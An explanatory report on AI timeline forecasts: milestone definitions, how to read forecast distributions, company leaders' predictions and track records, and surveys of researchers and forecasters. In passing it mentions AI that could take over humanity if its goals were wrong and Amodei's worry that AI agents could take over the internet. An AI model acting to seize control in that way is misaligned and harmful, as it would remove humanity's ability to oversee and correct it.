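# Are forecasts of transformative AI within two to three years credible?

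## What is being predicted, and what "two to three years" means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, but companies, governments and researchers make plans that depend on the answer, and a small field now tries to forecast it. Forecasters use evidence such as the opinions of people who build AI, surveys, trends in test scores, mathematical models, and measurements of how much AI already helps with its own development.

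As of late 2026, forecasts differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI that could replace an AI company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring panel survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050.

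A lot depends on whether 2027 or 2050 is closer to the truth. Lifland and colleagues conclude from the earlier date that the industry should pause frontier development or slow it substantially. Someone who trusts the later date would expect to have time to train specialists, write laws and found institutions. Narrower claims, such as the claim that AI is about to disrupt philosophy, also rest on the early dates. But the two dates are for different events, so the gap between them overstates the disagreement.

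### How companies make current models

Many arguments about dates depend on how today's models are made. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding. In pretraining, a company trains a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. This takes data, algorithms and compute (the processing power of specialised chips). In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Test-time compute is the processing power a model uses while answering, when it first writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning. This costs money on every question, in addition to the one-time cost of training. Agent scaffolding is the software around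 a model that lets it run programs, open files and work through a long task without a person directing each step.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as it can with code and much of mathematics. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls such work "clean" and contrasts it with "messy" work like running a shop, where goals are unclear, other people are involved and nobody agrees on what counts as success. He thinks it is still an open question how much training on clean tasks improves performance on messy ones. If it helps a lot, more of the same training might be enough to reach human level in both, but if it helps little, companies could end up with AI that is superb at programming and still mediocre at management. The harder milestones below involve messier work, so the later dates in a forecast depend most on how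 much the forecaster expects clean training to help with messy tasks.

### The milestones, roughly in order of difficulty

The lowest milestone in common use concerns programming. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and replace its entire coding staff. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead describes it as AI good enough that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This bar is somewhat easier to meet, because a company could have that preference and still find its engineers useful.

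The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is the one behind the 2027 forecast. At this point the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Besides coding ability, the AI needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expect a similar order, with AI first helping with programming, then handling parts of a project under human direction, then running whole research cycles. SAR is still a narrow milestone, since an AI could reach it and be poor at other work, such as practicing law.

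AGI is broader and much less settled. In general it means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but each forecaster sets their own threshold. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter and far more exact. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much as the human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could add some delay.

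80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the four-part definition of AGI used by Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, is both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, where AI lags, so a system could do every desk job and still not qualify. But it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, so a system could also qualify without being able to do most remote jobs. Other definitions are less demanding. The philosopher Toby Ord mentions in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best AI of the day was already AGI.

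Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at almost every kind of cognitive work. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. It requires more skill than the panel's AGI, because top experts are better than professionals at the 90th percentile, but its definition doesn't include any conditions on price or sale. A company could therefore run a TED-AI internally before any product met the panel's definition. Superintelligence is more capable still, and the AI Futures Project defines it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

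Automation of all occupations also includes physical work, and the wording of the question has greatly affected forecasts of it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, while for the automation of all occupations it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the need for economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility in both cases. 80,000 Hours finds the 69-year gap hard to explain because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Perhaps respondents pictured jobs that people would keep anyway, such as the priesthood, or did not think carefully about the question.

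Transformative AI has no fixed place in this order because it is defined by its effects rather than its skills. Ord's rough markers include AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Effects on that scale might follow soon after SAR if automated researchers quickly build much better AI, or come years after TED-AI if businesses and governments are slow to use it.

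Suppose Ana and Ben both expect an Automated Coder in 2027, SAR in 2029, TED-AI in 2031 and robots able to do any manual job in 2045. A journalist asks them when AGI will arrive. Ana says 2029, because she thinks the decisive moment is when AI takes over AI research. Ben says 2045, because he would not call AI generally intelligent until it can do any manual job. The journalist reports a 16-year gap between their forecasts, although they differ only in what they mean by AGI.

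Definitions explain only part of the gap between the real forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's AGI requires less skill, yet the median expert gives it only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. The conditions about price, sale and agreement might explain a few years of that difference, but are unlikely to explain a decade or more.

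### How to read a forecast

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years, and a single date summarizes that spread. The table shows an invented forecast, dated December 2026, for some milestone.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 10% | 32% |
| 2030 | 8% | 40% |
| 2031 | 6% | 46% |
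| 2032 | 5% | 51% |
| 2033–2035 | 12% | 63% |
| 2036–2040 | 12% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 13% | 88% |
| After 2060, or never | 12% | – |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2028. The median, the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%, is 2032. The median is later because the milestone cannot arrive before the forecast begins but can arrive very late, so the probability is concentrated in the early years and then declines over decades in a long tail. The forecast has no average date because, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out, any chance of "never" leaves the mean undefined unless the forecaster sets those cases aside.

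From December 2026, "two to three years" means by the end of 2028 or 2029. The person who made this forecast could truthfully say both that 2028 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably not arrive within three years (the chance that it does is 32%). A chance of about one in three is still large enough to plan for. In much of the public argument about timelines, people use one of these three statements to rebut another, though all three describe the same table.

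Real forecasts spread their probability over many years. In March 2026 Ord examined the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project then held for TED-AI. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and a tenth of the probability lay more than 25 years away. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038. In an interview with Wiblin in August, he kept to that date and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

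Several newspapers have already confused the two summaries, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It says they compared the group's old most likely year with newer medians or model outputs, and so reported a larger delay than had taken place. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but the original forecast was never a confident prediction of 2027.

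The conditions attached to these forecasts matter as much as the dates. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies agree to slow down, a later arrival will not show that these forecasts were wrong. Because somebody may intervene, the actual chance of SAR in 2027 is also lower than the headline suggests. The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

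Forecasts also differ in whether they say something could happen or will happen. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) covers a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then builds better AI. Clark thinks it more likely than before that this will "become possible" in 2027. That is a claim about what models will be able to do, and a company with such a model might still keep people in charge of the research. The "could" in the headline is an even weaker claim, because almost nothing that happens in 2027 would refute it.

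### What makes a forecast credible

A forecast can be credible even if it gives the event a less than even chance. Ord compares policymakers to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Both outcomes are credible, and the mayor would be foolish to plan for only one. So there are two claims to judge: that advanced AI has a substantial chance of arriving in the next two to three years, and that it is more likely than not to arrive in that time. The second claim needs much stronger evidence.

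For either claim, a forecast deserves trust if it has a clear definition, a stated probability, a method that others can check, and a track record behind it. Few have all four. Anthropic's prediction was too loosely defined to be proved true or false, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out a precise version and gives it a chance of about 6%. Wiblin calls fully automated AI research "imaginable" in 2027 and "plausible" in 2028, which would be hard to score afterwards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a rough number in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

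The AI Futures Project does well on method because it publishes its model and lets readers change the assumptions, but its final dates are partly judgement. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, and readers cannot reproduce that adjustment by running the model.

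No one has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived yet, but forecasters can score their predictions of the steps along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Professional forecasters have longer records, but mostly on political and economic events a few months or years ahead, and 80,000 Hours doubts that their skill carries over to something as distant and new as AGI.

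## What AI company leaders predict, and how their earlier predictions turned out

AI company leaders predict some of the earliest dates for transformative AI, and the dates of several of their earlier predictions have now passed. Their current predictions fall mostly between 2027 and 2029, but they describe quite different kinds of system.

### Current forecasts

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the company that is now Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, meaning 2028 or 2029. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and check whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In January he had set an even higher standard. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*,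 by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), quotes an interview in which Hassabis said that an AGI must also have physical intelligence and be able to invent a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and that solving other people's mathematical problems was nowhere near enough. A system could therefore meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI and still fall far short of Hassabis's.

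Hassabis was already using a definition of this kind in March 2025. StartupCafe's *Inteligența artificială generală va apărea în următorii 5-10 ani* (2025) reports that he described a system with all the complicated capabilities that people have. His predicted dates have moved a good deal since then. Two of the dates in the table come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* (2026).

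| When Hassabis spoke | What he said about AGI | Years this implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | StartupCafe |
| December 2025 | Could still be five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Marcus |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | The Decoder |
| About the end of May 2026 | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
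| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Free Press Journal |

Some of this movement is probably imprecise wording. In January 2025, two months before the first entry, Hassabis had said three to five years. At Davos in January 2026 he gave two answers that don't quite fit together. He told one interviewer five to ten years, and told another, in a session that the World Economic Forum published, that he was on "the same kind of timeline" as before, which was a 50% chance by the end of the decade. But between December 2025 and October 2026 the near end of his range moved two years earlier and the far end six years earlier, which is too large a change for wording alone to explain. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress in AI agents. It also lists what Hassabis described in April as unsolved: learning continuously after training, memory over long tasks, and reliable reasoning.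 Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's optimism, thinks Hassabis was right in January and expects no AGI this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave then.

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, forecasts an easier milestone that he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025), the system would have to pass a comprehensive set of such tasks, and teams with full access to it would then have to search for weak points for months and find none. In December 2025 Legg gave this a 50% chance by 2028. Digg reported that in late November 2026, with 13 months left, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%.

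Legg expects "full AGI", which could also devise scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI is close to what Hassabis calls AGI. By the figures Legg gave in December 2025, it would arrive between about 2030 and 2033. Unless Legg has since shortened that gap, Hassabis is now more optimistic than Legg, even though his date for AGI is later than Legg's date for minimal AGI.

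Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the terms "powerful AI" and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date. It could not tell how sure Anthropic was, because "we expect" suggests a chance above 50%, but in other statements Amodei and the company said only that such systems "could" arrive by then.

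Amodei has since become less definite about the date. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a prediction of 2026 or 2027 would probably not be "that far off". In February, he gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and thought it possible in one to three years, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial podría cambiar tu empleo en solo tres años* (2026). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws (the observed pattern of models improving as companies add computing power) continued for "only a year or two longer". That points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, about a year later than Anthropic's original date.

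OpenAI has announced a goal rather than a forecast. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. According to Harvey (2025), *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, the researcher would handle entire research projects by itself. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI declared the intern goal met and set a target of March 2028 for the researcher, which according to Fortune (2026) would be able to set its own research questions. It would still work under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach this goal without reaching the harder Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone. OpenAI gives no probability for the date, and companies often set targets they are quite likely to miss.

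### Inside knowledge and self-interest

Company leaders see models before the public does. For example, by 7 August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence of dangerous hacking ability in its then-unreleased Astra model and restricted research on it. This early access should help leaders forecast the next six months or so. It helps much less with forecasts for 2029, because nobody has trained those models yet and leaders have to extrapolate like everyone else.

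Legg and Amodei describe their own reasoning in these terms. Legg first published his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 on a blog at the end of 2011, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* (2023). He reasoned that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei defended a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter little compared with computing power, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. Both arguments may be right, and outsiders can judge them because neither depends on secret information.

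The main reason to discount the leaders' predictions is financial. Predicting that AGI is near supports a high share price and helps with recruitment. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public share sale, and that Elon Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to found an AI company or stay at one. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

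How much a leader's prediction should move a listener depends on how likely the leader would be to make it even if it were false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener gives AGI a 20% chance within three years, and thinks a company leader would predict it with 90% probability if it were coming and 60% if it were not. By Bayes' rule, hearing the prediction should raise the listener's estimate only to about 27%. If the leader had nothing to gain, and would predict AGI with only 20% probability if it were not coming, the estimate should rise to about 53%. Hassabis's change of mind is therefore stronger evidence than another prediction from someone who has always said "soon". Google already had reasons to sound optimistic in December 2025, when he was still saying that AGI could be ten years away.

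Events in autumn 2026 complicate the argument from self-interest. In September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly backed him. Hassabis had already said in January that a slightly slower pace would be good, according to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is hard to see why Anthropic would do this if Amodei's predictions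 were meant only to raise its share price.

But alarm can also serve a company, because a warning that its product may soon be too powerful to control advertises the product's power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has a different complaint. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that the big laboratories would end up writing the rules and keeping newcomers out because they can afford many lawyers. Others doubt that the companies will slow down much. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, said in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) that the companies "need to walk the talk" and that he did not expect them to stop. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving future models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026)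 found this offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

The postponed training run and the halted releases are real sacrifices, so they are fair evidence that Amodei believes his forecast. His record of past predictions is more useful than his motives for judging how well he forecasts.

### Forecasts that have come due

In his October 2026 review of the previous 18 months, Todd found that company leaders were almost the only group to have overestimated the pace of progress, and only slightly, while researchers and forecasting panels had underestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months. Todd had already taken a side in this debate, arguing in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His review also covers only a short period of unusually fast progress, which favours the leaders'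 predictions.

AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions, gives a much harsher score. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The scores differ partly because the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss, whereas Todd asks how late it was. The Ledger also collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful. The individual cases are more informative than the overall scores.

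The best-known prediction dates from March 2025, when Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within 12. He did not say whose code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) charitably assumed he meant code at Anthropic, and concluded that even this was untrue seven months later. *2025 in AI predictions* graded the forecast "false in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Infobae reports that in February 2026 Amodei said the 90% figure had become true inside Anthropic. Yet at the end of November Freedom Bunker put Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's systems at "more than 80%".

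The two figures may count different things. If Amodei's statement is right, the forecast came true for his company after about 11 months, well within the time Todd's rule allows. If the true share is still below 90%, the forecast is late even by that rule. Either way, the share of lines is a poor measure of how much engineering remains for people to do. Amodei said at Davos that some of his engineers no longer write code, but edit what the model writes and do the work around it.

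At the same event he made the stronger prediction that models might be six to 12 months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from end to end. OpenAI's figures suggest that models won't be doing all of it by January 2027, when the 12 months end. Over the six months before the company's September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

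Critics also hold an older statement against Amodei. He gave a timeline of two to three years in both August 2023 and January 2025, so his date appears to have slipped, but the two statements were about different systems. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model might be two or three years away that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and it is reasonable to say that this arrived on time. The 2025 statement was about AI that is better than people at most tasks. Many listeners took the 2023 remark as a forecast of AGI, and on that reading it failed.

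Musk's record is the worst of the group, and differing definitions of AGI don't excuse it. Asked in May 2024 when AGI would arrive, he said "next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* (2025) reports that in late 2024 he expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. By March 2025 his date for AGI was 2026. At Davos in January 2026 he predicted it "by year-end", provided that xAI could build enough infrastructure, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). A predicted date that moves back a year every year contains almost no information about when AGI will arrive. His current deadline is less than four weeks away, although a loose enough definition could still make the prediction correct.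 In September, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026) noted that executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently claimed that AGI was already here, which Legg called premature.

The Ledger also lists Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. At OpenAI itself, it looks more like a delay. The median researcher there used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026 but worked with them daily by mid-August. The company met its goal of an automated research intern on schedule, but Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. The definition covers only well-defined tasks of up to a few days, under human direction.

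Some bold predictions have come true. Todd credits former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted AI's breakthrough in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Todd's rule is based on short-range forecasts, so applying it to longer ones requires an assumption. If leaders are late by up to a year regardless of the forecast's length, Hassabis's "two to three years" means two to four years, or 2028 to 2030. If their lateness grows in proportion, so that things take up to three times as long as they say, it means two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. We can't yet tell which assumption is better, because leaders have made few long-range forecasts precise enough to score. Anthropic's date for powerful AI will be a good test, and Redwood Research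 expects it to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. Another test will come by August 2027, because Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, said in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, according to TechBullion.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports Amodei's worry that in six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet. This prediction, like Jack Clark's remark about recursive self-improvement, is too loosely worded to score as right or wrong.

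### Older failures

Informed people have expected human-level machines before. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction.

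In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger grades this as missed, and hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton was broadly right that software would become good at reading scans, but he treated the part of the job that is easiest to check as if it were the whole job. Radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the result. It would be easy to make the same mistake with Amodei's forecast about lines of code, by treating writing code as the whole of a software engineer's job.

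These cases are good evidence that eminent, technically skilled forecasters can be wrong by decades. They also show that financial interest is not the only source of error. Simon was a professor with no AI company to promote, and his forecast was off by more than those of today's AI company leaders are likely to be.

These failed predictions are weak evidence that today's forecasts are wrong. People remember them because they failed, and failed predictions by skeptics are also easy to find, including Marcus's verdict on Schmidt. If human-level AI does arrive one day, every forecast that named an earlier date will have been wrong, so the record of failed forecasts a year before its arrival would look much the same as in a world where it never arrives.

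The forecasters' evidence has also changed since 1965. Simon extrapolated from a few programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he had no measured trend to rely on. Amodei can cite more than a decade of data on how models improve with computing power. His forecast could still fail as Hinton's did, if the measurements mostly cover the parts of human work that are easy to check.

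## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Academic researchers and professional forecasters have less to gain than company leaders from predicting that AGI is near. They generally expect it later, with central estimates ranging from 2033 to 2050. But these dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Since 2025, AI has also progressed faster than these groups predicted in many of their shorter-range forecasts.

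### What AI researchers expect

The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and separately when machines will be able to take over every occupation. Both questions include physical work, so they set a much higher bar than the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone. In the table, the dates up to 2023 come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2024 dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

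| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of "all tasks" by | 50% chance of "all occupations" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

To get these dates, Grace and colleagues collect three points from each respondent, such as the years by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. They fit a smooth curve to each person's points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Averaging hides much of the disagreement between respondents. In 2023 the average curve passed 10% in 2027, which could mean that nearly every researcher saw a 10% chance of arrival by then, or that one in ten was certain of it and the rest ruled it out. The individual answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away.

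The format of the question also changes the answer. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and supplied the probabilities. In 2023, the first group put the 50% date for "all tasks" 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast in either format. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

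The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger still, at 56 years or more in every round. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast when four particular jobs would be automated and then name one they expected to be among the last. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have made their forecasts later.

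One of the four jobs was AI researcher, the closest match to SAR. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do the job by 2033 and 10% by 2043. Yet on the average curve, machines have a 10% chance of beating people at every task, including AI research, by 2027. Part of this conflict arises because a few very early answers raise an average but not a median. The rest suggests that many respondents gave rough impressions without checking that they were consistent.

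AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting a single median year. When their answers about tasks and occupations are pooled, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they predate most of the progress in AI agents and all of the recent breakthroughs in mathematics. It invited 19,874 researchers who had published papers in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. This under-representation probably makes the forecast dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence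 Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier companies.

In a more recent but much smaller survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is an easy standard to meet. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Just over half thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe that the breakthrough has already happened or will come within five years. Even with perfect random sampling, a survey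 of 103 people could be off by ten percentage points.

### The LEAP panel and its 2050 date

The best-known late date, 2050, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month, together with superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. This lets it track how their views change and later score their answers.

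In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then forecast the year in which this will happen, assuming that it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. For the year, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median answers were 80% for the probability and 2047 for the year.

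The 2050 date therefore excludes the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% accounts for that chance.

| By | Chance, assuming AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This date is only an illustration, because the true curve may not be straight and the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

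The same method gives a very rough figure for the next three years. If the 20% probability by 2039 is spread evenly from spring 2026, the chance by the end of 2029 is about 5%.

The need for agreement also makes the forecast date later. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 but thinks colleagues will take three years to acknowledge it should answer 2033.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in two ways. The main text of its post uses the definition given earlier, with the 90th-percentile professional and the limit on cost. A footnote requires the AI to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks and sets no limit on cost, which is close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). If panellists used the footnote's definition, 2050 is their date for the harder milestone, and they would expect the easier one somewhat sooner. Their forecast would still be decades later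 than the AI Futures Project's.

Another question in the same wave is closer to transformative AI because it concerns AI's effects. It used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their impact on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 but no higher by 2040, a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together give a 35% chance of effects at least as large as those of agriculture by 2040, compared with only about 20% for AGI by 2039. The difference is partly because the first figure is based on averages and the second is a median. But some panellists may also think that AI can transform society without outperforming professionals in every occupation, or before most of their colleagues call it AGI.

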